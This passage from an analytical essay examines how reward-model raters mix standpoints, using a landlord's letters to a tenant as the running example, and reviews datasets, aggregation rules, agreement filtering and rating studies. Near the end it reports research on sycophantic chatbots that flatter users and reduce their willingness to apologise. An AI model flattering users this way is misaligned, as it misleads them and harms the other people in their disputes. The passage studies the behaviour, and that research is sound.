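NVIDIA's guidelines are unusually detailed. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters labelled two datasets that developers often use for safety training: Anthropic's helpful and harmless data from 2022 and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. A recent dataset has a much simpler instruction. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history.

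| Dataset and label | The rater's task | Whose interest it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Pick the answer that better addresses the prompt, going only by quality, clarity and relevance | The user's, by implication | Whether to serve the user's wishes or interests |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | Check each answer against 19 categories of harm, then pick the safer one | Anyone's | How to compare harms to different people |
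| Anthropic (2022), helpfulness and harmfulness | Apply one's own understanding of the words | Nobody's | Nearly everything |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, overall preference | Pick the answer one would prefer to receive as a user | The rater's own wishes | The rater's longer-term interests, and everyone else's |

PKU-SafeRLHF separates its two labels more cleanly than HelpSteer2. A rater who judges helpfulness only by quality, clarity and relevance has no reason to give letter A a lower helpfulness rating because of the tenant. But the dataset also comes in a version with a single label that combines helpfulness and safety, and a reward model trained on that version doesn't score the two separately.

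Anthropic's instruction is the kind that leads to what Coyne calls fragmentation, and it leaves raters to choose both a standpoint and a role. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected like-minded raters, which narrows the range of views, but raters can agree with the researchers even if no one has decided whose interest a label serves.

The instruction in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to fixing a standpoint, because the rater is the user. The researchers generated two answers to each question, one using a chatbot with access to facts about the participant and one without that access, and kept 821 judgments from 87 people. When the chatbot had an ordinary prompt to use the facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the unpersonalised one 41.9% of the time.

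The labels were still inconsistent when the standpoint was fixed. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. Some disagreement in any dataset is therefore noise, even when every rater has the same person in mind.

Judging on the user's behalf went worse. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the question, the personal facts and both answers, and asked which answer the user would prefer. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, it was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always picking the answer without personal facts. This tested a model rather than human raters, but most human raters know less about the user than GPT-5.2 did.

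Even this instruction covers only the participant's interests. The personal facts sometimes involve friends and relatives, whom the researchers' rules for anonymising the data also protect. But a participant choosing the answer they would like to receive has no reason to consider whether a friend would want to appear in it.

### Why ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads

ArmoRM has separate helpfulness heads for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback because humans rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, using different rubrics. Wang and colleagues kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness separate for the same reason, although they considered the two attributes quite similar.

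This was a sensible precaution, since attributes with the same name can measure different things. HelpSteer briefly defines complexity as the intellectual depth of an answer, while the HelpSteer2 guidelines focus mostly on how difficult the language is. UltraFeedback rates instruction-following separately, whereas the NVIDIA team treats it as part of helpfulness, so an average of the two helpfulness ratings would have had no clear meaning.

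But ArmoRM separates its heads by the source of the ratings, j, so they estimate r(x, y, a, j). A score with a known standpoint s would be r(x, y, a, s). GPT-4 and the HelpSteer raters get separate heads even if all of them were thinking of the user, and the 200 HelpSteer raters share one head even if half of them were thinking of the user and the other half were thinking of everyone affected.

Suppose the HelpSteer head gives letter A 0.8 for helpfulness and the UltraFeedback head gives it 0.5. GPT-4 might be a harsher judge, or its rubric might cover less. The datasets also contain different answers, and rescaling both sets of ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make a 0.5 mean the same thing in each. One group of judges might also have taken the tenant into account. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to run the substitution test with the same judge, rubric and answers.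 The gating network can't do this, because moving weight from one helpfulness head to the other changes how much each source of ratings counts.

It is also hard to tell whose interest ArmoRM's other heads represent. Four of the 19 heads are overall scores, so their names don't specify a property. Only one, the true-or-false label from BeaverTails, is about safety, and it records whether an answer is safe but not for whom.

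### Does "helpful" already mean the user and "harmless" everyone else?

Defenders of current reward models can reasonably reply that the models already separate standpoints under other names, with helpfulness representing the user's standpoint and harmlessness everyone else's. Much of the wording in the rating instructions supports them. HelpSteer2's descriptions of its helpfulness levels repeatedly refer to what the user wanted, and PKU-SafeRLHF excludes safety from helpfulness. If they are right, a developer who wants separate standpoints mostly needs to rename the heads.

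Self-harm is a problem for this view. If a user asks for ways to hurt themselves and the chatbot provides them, the answer fails HelpSteer2's safety check because it promotes harm to an individual's health, and that individual is the user. An answer explaining how to hurt a neighbour fails for the same reason, but there helpfulness and safety concern two different people. When the user asks about self-harm, the conflict is between what the user wants and what is good for them.

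Bad medical advice raises the same difficulty, and the guidelines include an example. A user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer says that eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul, and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. The example ratings are 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and a fail for safety. The guidelines don't explain the fail, which could be for the advice or for the insult, but either would most likely harm the user or whoever the user is asking for. So the user's interests affected a rating that was supposed to be about everyone else, and the same bad advice probably lowered all three ratings.

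It is hard to identify a victim of profanity. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, a response fails if it contains any curse word. But a novelist who asks for a realistic argument between two dockers may get exactly the dialogue they wanted, and nobody else has to see it. The rule may exist for readers who dislike swearing, or to protect the reputation of a company that sells the chatbot. Neither is a third party to the novelist's request in the way that the tenant is to the landlord's.

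The helpfulness side of the reply is doubtful too. RewardBench's safety category tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a user makes an unsafe request. The NVIDIA team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, its first two datasets. The HelpSteer2 version scored 92.8 in this category, slightly above ArmoRM's 92.2, even though only ArmoRM has a safety head. The HelpSteer version, trained with the same five attribute names, scored 56.8, where guessing would give 50.

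Something in HelpSteer2's ratings other than a safety label must have taught the model to prefer refusals. Most likely, raters gave low helpfulness scores to answers that complied with dangerous requests. HelpSteer's prompts were mainly workplace tasks such as summarising documents, so its raters would have seen few such requests. The comparison is imperfect because the team also tuned the weights on the five heads to do best on RewardBench. Still, a head that only measured whether users got what they wanted should favour the answer that complies.

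A better version of this view is that helpfulness covers the user's wishes and safety covers everybody's interests, including the user's. This handles self-harm and bad medical advice, and it is closer to what the guidelines contain. But the two heads then no longer separate people, because the safety head pools the user, third parties and the public, so a fail for letter A would look the same as a fail for the eczema advice.

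It also counts third parties only when something bad happens to them. Letter B offers the tenant money to move. A letter C that politely asked the tenant to leave without offering anything would be worse for the tenant, but both letters would pass the safety check. Under the revised view, helpfulness depends on the landlord's wishes, so the tenant's gain from the money would not raise either score. Someone rating the letters for the tenant would see the difference at once.

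### How much principles leave to raters

If the instructions leave this much open, raters must be making many of the decisions themselves. Buyl and colleagues measured how often this happens, borrowing the legal idea of discretion, the latitude a judge has when the rules don't settle a case. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots with input from the public. For each pair of answers in the two safety datasets, they asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each principle, and allowed it to choose neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

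- consensus, if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other
- conflict, if two principles favour different answers
- indifference, if no principle favours either answer

Principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs. In these cases a rater has to decide which principle matters more. Where there was consensus, raters had no such decision to make, and Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when they chose the other answer anyway:

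arbitrariness = P(rater goes against the consensus | the principles are in consensus and the rater prefers one answer)

The figure was 28.9% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4% for the single overall label, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Reward models trained on the data had figures close to the human raters', at 21–23% on Anthropic's data and about 13–14% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

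"Arbitrary" is too strong for some of these choices. Neither dataset's raters were working from the 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if the other 20 give no reason to prefer either answer, and it depends on how well GPT-4o reads the answers. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this mostly shows that GPT-4o's judgments are consistent with each other. A rater who goes against the consensus may have been careless, or may have considered something that isn't on the list, such as the interests of a particular person.

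Buyl and colleagues also worked out which principles tended to win when two of them conflicted. They gave each principle c a priority w_c and fitted the priorities to the raters' choices with the same formula that Bradley–Terry models use for answers:

P(the rater sides with c over c′) = sigmoid(w_c − w_c′)

In Anthropic's harmlessness data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, though no principle won every time. Helping and obeying the user came near the bottom, as one would expect when the task is to spot harm. Reward models trained on these labels ranked the principles in much the same order as the raters, with 14–21% of pairs reversed. Chatbots trained with those reward models did not move closer to the raters' order. The share of reversed pairs went from 69% before training to 71% after it for a Llama 3 chatbot, and from 39% to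 44% for a Mistral chatbot. These chatbot figures come from asking the chatbots to compare answers, which Llama 3 did poorly throughout, so they may not reflect how the chatbots write.

Buyl and colleagues study which principles raters put first, and they treat whom a model serves as a separate question. But some of their 21 principles specify whom to serve. One is about being helpful to the user, another puts the common good above individual preferences, and a third puts the needs of marginalised communities first. When principles like these conflict, a rater who chooses between them is also choosing whose interests to put first.

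The figure of 15–20% leaves out any case in which the only disagreement is over whose harm counts more. The principle on harm covers harm to "the user or anyone else", so GPT-4o had to give a single verdict on both. If one answer is riskier for the user and the other is riskier for a neighbour, GPT-4o chooses one answer or neither, and the method records no conflict within the principle.

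## How one score comes to average several standpoints

When the instructions don't specify whose interest counts, some raters will judge letter A by the landlord's interest and others by the tenant's. If the developer trains one head on all their labels, the result is standpoint mixing. What the head learns depends on whether the labels are ratings or comparisons.

### Ratings produce a weighted mean

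Suppose a share p_s of the raters takes standpoint s, and their individual errors average out to zero. Squared-error training then looks for the score h that minimises

sum over s of p_s × (h − r(x, y, a, s))²

plus a term for the raters' errors, which doesn't depend on h. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = sum over s of p_s × r(x, y, a, s)

The head therefore learns the mean label, with each standpoint weighted by the share of raters who happened to take it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, and show that least-squares regression converges to the average over it. Their examples include the rater's identity, irrational choices and the pooling of labels collected for different objectives.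 They don't mention standpoints, but a standpoint fits the definition.

Letter A scores 0.9 for the landlord and 0.1 for the tenant, and letter B scores 0.5 and 0.6. The head's scores are then:

| Raters judging for the landlord | Letter A | Letter B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.53 | A |
| about 56% | 0.54 | 0.54 | tie |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

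The two letters tie when 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.6 − 0.1p, or p = 5/9. Nobody's judgment of either letter changes from row to row. A small change in who signs up to rate, or in the wording of one instruction, could change which letter the chatbot learns to write.

When 70% of raters judge for the landlord, the head gives letter A a score of 0.66, which matches neither standpoint. Hiring more raters would only make the 0.66 more precise. The disagreement leaves an error that training can't remove, equal to p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the two standpoints. That is 0.21 × 0.8² = 0.134 for letter A and 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.002 for letter B. A developer who assumed that all raters were estimating the same thing would mistake the disagreement over letter A for carelessness.

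### Comparisons produce a vote

With comparisons, the mixture affects how often each letter wins:

P(A beats B) = sum over s of p_s × P(A beats B, judged from s)

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer letter A and choose it with probability 0.6, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and choose A with probability 0.1. A then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of comparisons. Strength of preference affects this result because choices are noisy, and raters with a weak preference often pick the other letter. Developers normally want more consistent raters, but if these raters always picked the letter they preferred, A would win 60% of comparisons and the result would reverse.

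A Bradley–Terry head matches the 40% with a score gap of log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. The first group's own gap is +0.41 and the second group's is −2.20, so their weighted average is −0.64, not −0.41. A single gap can still reproduce the win rate between two letters, but with more answers, one set of scores generally can't reproduce all the win rates. This is because a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters does not itself follow a Bradley–Terry model, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves.

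The head instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on data with hidden context ranks answers in exactly this order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, the fitted scores predict the right average win rate for every answer. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often must have the higher score. Both proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and actual average win rates to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

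Borda count can give odd results with more than two answers. Suppose there is also letter C, the polite request with no money attached, and that 60% of raters judge for the landlord and nobody makes random errors.

| Letter | For the landlord | For the tenant | Mean rating | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 70% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 20% |

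Letter A has the highest mean rating and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But B beats C every time, so B has the highest Borda count, and the fitted scores give B a 0.58 probability of beating A. Without C, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Adding C doesn't change the mean ratings of A and B, so it can't change which of them ranks higher by mean rating.

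Shirali and colleagues checked how often the choice of alternatives matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Because the comparisons were simulated, the result shows only that the effect is possible under realistic patterns of disagreement.

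Comparisons can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. In an invented example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Comparisons therefore favour leaving the grant out, even though averaging ratings on a common scale would favour including it because the benefit to poorer students is large. A tenant could lose out in the same way if few raters have the tenant in mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight can be dangerous, so the mean isn't always the better rule.

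Before training, many developers take the majority choice for each pair and discard the vote split. According to later work by Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, letter A returns to first place with two wins, and the 40% who judged for the tenant have no effect on whether A beats B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility learning from comparisons can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method achieves. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and raters who prefer A with probability sigmoid(c × utility gap), so a larger c means more consistent raters. For large c, choosing the Borda winner has a worst-case distortion of at least about c. With one comparison per user,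 no method can guarantee a distortion below about c/2. If c is 10, a rater with a utility gap of 0.3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, but no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win probabilities without turning them into scores, reaches this limit. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses could be much smaller.

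### Why one output can't be taken apart

A developer who has only the head's 0.66 for letter A can't recover the two standpoints' scores, 0.9 and 0.1. Even if the developer knows that 70% of raters judged from the landlord's standpoint, scores of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.66 from both standpoints, would give the same mean. Scoring more letters doesn't help, since each one adds one known number and two unknown ones.

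Separate landlord-only labels would solve the problem in principle. If landlords scored letter A at 0.9, the tenant's score would be (0.66 − 0.7 × 0.9) / 0.3 = 0.1. But dividing by 0.3, the tenants' share of the raters, turns an error of 0.03 in the head's score into an error of 0.10 in the tenant's, and a smaller share would magnify the error further.

Comparisons don't even reveal the mean. All three groups of raters below produce the same data about letters A and B:

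| Raters | A wins | Gap the head learns | Average of the raters' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose A with probability 0.6, 40% with probability 0.1 | 40% | −0.41 | −0.64 |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.4 | 40% | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 30% choose A with probability 0.99, 70% with probability 0.147 | 40% | −0.41 | +0.15 |

In the last group, letter A has the higher average, but the head still scores B higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers raters who make no random errors, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to raters who do.

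Getting further requires more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater are enough, under some structural conditions, to identify the types of rater and how common each is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences can't identify the types and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The results can be reconciled because a ranking of three answers also contains several comparisons known to come from one person. Both methods use this link between judgments, but it helps identify standpoints only if each rater keeps to one. Someone who judges the first pair from the landlord's standpoint and the second from the tenant's would look like a third type of rater.

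Response times offer another way to recover the average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which people choose faster when they care more, so response times give information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone doesn't. The method works even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. It was tested on synthetic data and an existing dataset on choices over time, because the usual chatbot datasets don't record response times. The method also assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding, which seems doubtful when some answer for themselves and others try to imagine a tenant's position. It recovers only the average, so the tenant's score would still be unknown.

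A head that predicts a spread of scores, like Dorka's, can at least show that something has been mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where raters judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. For one type of model, the share of variation in predicted utility that came from differences between answers was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and only 0.53 on both together. The models had no information about which half a label came from.

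The researchers also tested the effect of mixing on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts when trained on the helpful half of the data, 3.7% when trained on the harmless half and 25.1% when trained on both. With a model that predicted a spread of scores, judging answers by a near-worst score instead of the mean cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

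This experiment mixed attributes rather than standpoints, and a spread of scores would be harder to interpret for the landlord's letters. The head might predict one cluster of scores near 0.9 for letter A and another near 0.1. The scores would not identify the lower cluster as the tenant's, and raters with different tastes could produce the same two clusters.

### When the shares vary

So far, the same share of raters has taken each standpoint throughout. In practice, the prompt probably affects whom raters think about. The head then learns

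h(x, y) = sum over s of p_s(x) × r(x, y, a, s)

Suppose the landlord's request mentions that the tenant has a newborn baby, and this makes more raters think of the tenant. If the share of raters who judge from the landlord's standpoint fell from 70% to 50%, letter B would overtake letter A even if every score from each standpoint stayed the same. The head would have learned a shift in whose help raters have in mind, though it would look like a change in which letter is more helpful. It could then apply this shift to other prompts that mention babies, including ones where the tenant's interests are no different.

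The share can also depend on the answer. Letter A's false claims might remind raters of the tenant, while the milder letter B leaves them thinking about the landlord. With a 50% landlord share for A and 70% for B, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.53. Each score is a correct mean of its labels, but the two means use different weights, so comparing them doesn't show what any fixed group of raters would prefer. Having each rater judge both letters together should reduce this problem, because the rater is more likely to keep the same person in mind.

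*MiCRo* (2025) describes a model that allows for changing shares. It treats each preference as coming from one of K hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over k of w_k(x) × sigmoid(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

The weights w_k depend on the prompt, which suits a mixture of standpoints, but the subpopulations are unlabeled. Subpopulation 2 might be raters thinking of third parties, or people who like short answers. It can also be hard to tell whether a new prompt has changed the weights or the scores, since either would change the win rate.

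### What filtering for agreement removes

Disagreement between raters is one of the few visible signs of mixing, and developers often filter it out. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who made HelpSteer2, give the most detailed account of this filtering. Three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. The team later dropped any prompt where the remaining helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Together with other checks, this filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

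The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Rise after improvements | Rise after the final cut | Kappa at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
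| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Some of the first rise is probably real improvement, since the team also clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters. The published figures don't separate that improvement from the effect of keeping the closest three ratings. The second rise comes from selection alone. The team used the helpfulness ratings to choose what to drop, and agreement rose by 0.085 on helpfulness and by about 0.01 on complexity and verbosity.

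Filtering is a sensible way to remove possible mistakes, but it can also remove a standpoint. Wang and colleagues give the example of ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, where one person may have misread the task. Filtering changes the label from the mean of 0.8 to 0. Now suppose letter A gets ratings of 4, 4 and 4 from people thinking of the landlord and 1 and 1 from people thinking of the tenant. Filtering raises the mean from 2.8 to 4.0. The three remaining ratings agree perfectly, but all of them come from people thinking of the landlord.

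If landlord raters always give letter A a 4 and tenant raters always give it a 1, the procedure amounts to a majority vote among five raters. With 70% of raters judging for the landlord, the label will be 4 about 84% of the time, so the tenant's weight in the head's score falls from 0.30 to 0.16. If the tenant raters had given the letter a 2, the gap would have been too small to trigger the filter, and the tenant's weight would have stayed at 0.30. The filter therefore reduces the minority standpoint's weight when the two standpoints differ most.

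Some of the same researchers later helped restore the discarded ratings. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Kappa on the unfiltered data was 0.389. They read a sample of these disagreements and found that verbosity played a part in 44%, formatting in 32% and errors in 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes.

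That undermines the case for treating disagreement as noise, but it is weak evidence for standpoint mixing, because none of the ten categories concerns whose interest the rater had in mind. Two raters who disagree about length usually both want to help the user. Some disagreements in categories such as verbosity could come from differences in standpoint, as with the paragraph in letter B that only the tenant needs, but nobody has sorted them by standpoint.

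The scores of reward models trained on the filtered or averaged labels barely reflect the conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's combined labels. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. Ordinary single-score models were no better than chance at identifying the contested pairs. A head that predicted the whole distribution of ratings scored 0.648, where 0.5 is chance, which is useful but far from reliable.

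*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) found a similar weakness in a small test with 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at 0.57 when it had several. Training the model to give answers closer scores when simulated raters disagreed raised the second correlation to 0.63.

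### When mixing does no harm

Pooling labels is harmless for attributes that don't depend on standpoint, such as the accuracy of a letter's legal claims. Averaging then just reduces the raters' errors.

For helpfulness, mixing is also fairly safe when the answers rank in the same order from every standpoint, as with right and wrong solutions to an algebra problem. If the shares stay fixed, any weighted mean preserves that order, and so does Borda count. This guarantee can still fail in practice, because a real head can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear head trained on comparisons can rank two answers against the raters' unanimous preference, because the same few weights must also fit many other comparisons. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

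Siththaranjan and colleagues give another condition, which applies to learning from comparisons. If hidden context makes each answer's utility deviate from its mean independently, and the deviations follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. This condition is plausible for random carelessness but not for standpoints. With equal shares of the two standpoints, the landlord's and tenant's scores differ from the mean by 0.4 for letter A but by only 0.05 for letter B. The deviations also aren't independent, since the same standpoint determines a rater's view of both letters.

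Finally, a developer might want the average. Someone who thinks the landlord and the tenant should count equally could assign half the raters to each standpoint, train on their ratings, and accept scores of 0.50 and 0.55 as the intended result. But that developer would have to know which standpoint each label came from, and so could keep the two sets of labels apart with little extra work.

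## Experiments on whether the standpoint changes the rating

Pooling labels from several standpoints distorts a score only if raters give different labels when they judge for different people. A direct test would have people rate the same chatbot answers twice, first for the user and then for someone else the answers affect. Nobody seems to have published this test. The closest published experiment used images, and several others cover parts of the question.

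### Two ratings of the same image

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had people rate 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. (They are mostly at Google, and are not the Wangs behind ArmoRM or HelpSteer2.) The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a dataset of prompts designed to draw unsafe pictures out of image generators. The 637 raters were spread across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each looked at about 50 images and answered two questions on a five-point scale, scored from 0 to 4:

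- "How harmful or offensive do you find this image"
- "How harmful or offensive would any other people find this image"

With "unsure" answers excluded, 79% of raters (about 503 people) gave higher average scores on the second question. About 11% (68 people) gave higher averages on the first, and the rest had identical averages. Most gaps were small, though about a quarter of raters scored others more than half a point above themselves. Only two people scored themselves more than half a point above others.

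| Raters | How harmful I find it | How harmful others would find it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

The gap was significantly larger for men than for women, and for White raters than for other raters. Wang and colleagues suspected that people react more strongly to pictures of their own group, so they repeated the comparisons without those pictures. Dropping 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the difference between men and women (0.155 before, 0.140 after). Dropping 200 images related to race or nationality also barely changed the difference between White and other raters (0.071 before, 0.074 after).

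The same person answered both questions about each image, so differences between people can't explain the gap. Random error can't either, because it would push about as many raters one way as the other. Changing the question therefore changed the rating, but it is much less clear whether it changed the standpoint.

### Forecasting an opinion and judging an interest

The researchers call the two scores "harm-to-self" and "harm-to-others", but both questions are about opinions of the image, not about whom it would actually hurt. The first score is the rater's own verdict, which can include concern for other people. For example, a man may find a sexualised picture of a secretary offensive because of how it treats women. The second is the rater's prediction of other people's verdicts.

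The landlord's letters show how much a forecast of a tenant's opinion can differ from a judgment of the tenant's interest. A tenant who doesn't know the law might find letter A reasonable, even though it overstates the landlord's rights. A rater forecasting that tenant's opinion should give the letter a low harm score, while a rater judging the tenant's interest should give it a high one. The scores could be reversed for letter B if a proud tenant finds its offer of money insulting but would be better off taking it. In Coyne's terms, the forecast is evidence about a community's views and the judgment of interest is evidence about facts, so each needs its own raters and checks.

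One can check a forecast by asking the people it concerns, and the means in the table allow a rough check, though Wang and colleagues don't make it. If "other people" meant people like the rest of the panel, the average forecast should match the average of the raters' own verdicts. Men's forecasts averaged 1.13 and women's 1.21, while their own verdicts averaged 0.77 and 0.98. Either the panel overestimated how harmful its own members would find the images, or raters took "any other people" to include the most easily offended viewer. Both explanations would produce a gap between the columns without any change in whose interests count.

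The groups were also closer together in their forecasts than in their own verdicts. Across the five ethnic groups, the averages span 0.39 points for the first question and 0.20 for the second. That makes sense if all the groups were trying to predict roughly the same public. The study's measure of agreement points the same way, at 0.658 for others and 0.568 for oneself. (The paper's text states the opposite, that raters were more consistent about harm to themselves, but this doesn't fit its own figures.)

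The researchers acknowledge that nobody told raters who the "others" were. Some raters may have pictured the general public and some a particular community. The researchers recommend that safety ratings separate harm to oneself from harm to others. This would be an improvement, but the question about harm to others would still need to specify who the others are and whether it concerns their opinion or their welfare.

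Forecasts of what other people feel can also be poor. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions writers said they were expressing in their posts with those that other people and language models attributed to the posts. Agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.45. Readers from the writer's own group did only slightly better than outsiders, with average F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.28 (F1 penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions). Raters can also be very poor stand-ins for another group. In the Google study, all the Black raters labelled one image safe while all the others labelled it unsafe, and the image's prompt included a racial slur against Black people.

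### Users and outsiders rating the same answers

Most raters of chatbot answers are outsiders who didn't ask the question. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, provide a test of whether this matters. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated, from 1 to 100, the answers they received in their own conversations. New participants either read or listened to the same answers and rated them. The readers' ratings averaged only 0.41 points higher than the original users', a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4o's ratings of the same texts were about 10 points higher.

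This is the best evidence that standpoint makes little difference, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Broukhim and colleagues avoided the conversations that PRISM's designers meant to be controversial, removed offensive or distressing content, and left out refusals. Few of the remaining answers could have harmed anybody, so an answer that suited the user probably suited everyone. The outsiders were presumably also trying to judge what would suit the user. Equal averages can also hide opposite rankings. If users scored letter A at 80 and letter B at 60 while outsiders did the reverse, both groups would average 70.

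The listeners preferred the same answer as the readers on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. When they explained their choices, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers wrote more about "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listening may lead raters to ask whether an answer serves the person. If so, the format changed what raters had in mind even though the instructions stayed the same. But listeners and readers also disagreed much more often on prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn (68%, against 35% of the others), so the listeners may have used the context differently.

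Research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, comes closer to a real conflict of interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

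On seven-point scales, flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the two imagined disputes and by 1.03 in the real ones. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet people rated the flattering replies more highly. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that rated quality rose by about 9% in both the first imagined dispute and the real conflicts.

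In the real conflicts, the other person became less likely to receive an apology. The flattering chatbot also mentioned that person and their point of view less often. A reward model trained on the users' quality ratings would therefore tend to favour answers that are worse for the other person. This is good evidence that users' ratings don't fully reflect how a reply affects the other person. It doesn't directly show that standpoint changes the rating, because Cheng and colleagues never had the other person rate the replies.

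It is also hard to tell whose interest the users neglected. Someone who refuses to apologise may lose a friend, so a rater judging for the user's own long-term good might rate the flattering reply as low as the friend would. Ratings that users give in the moment can even differ from what they say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

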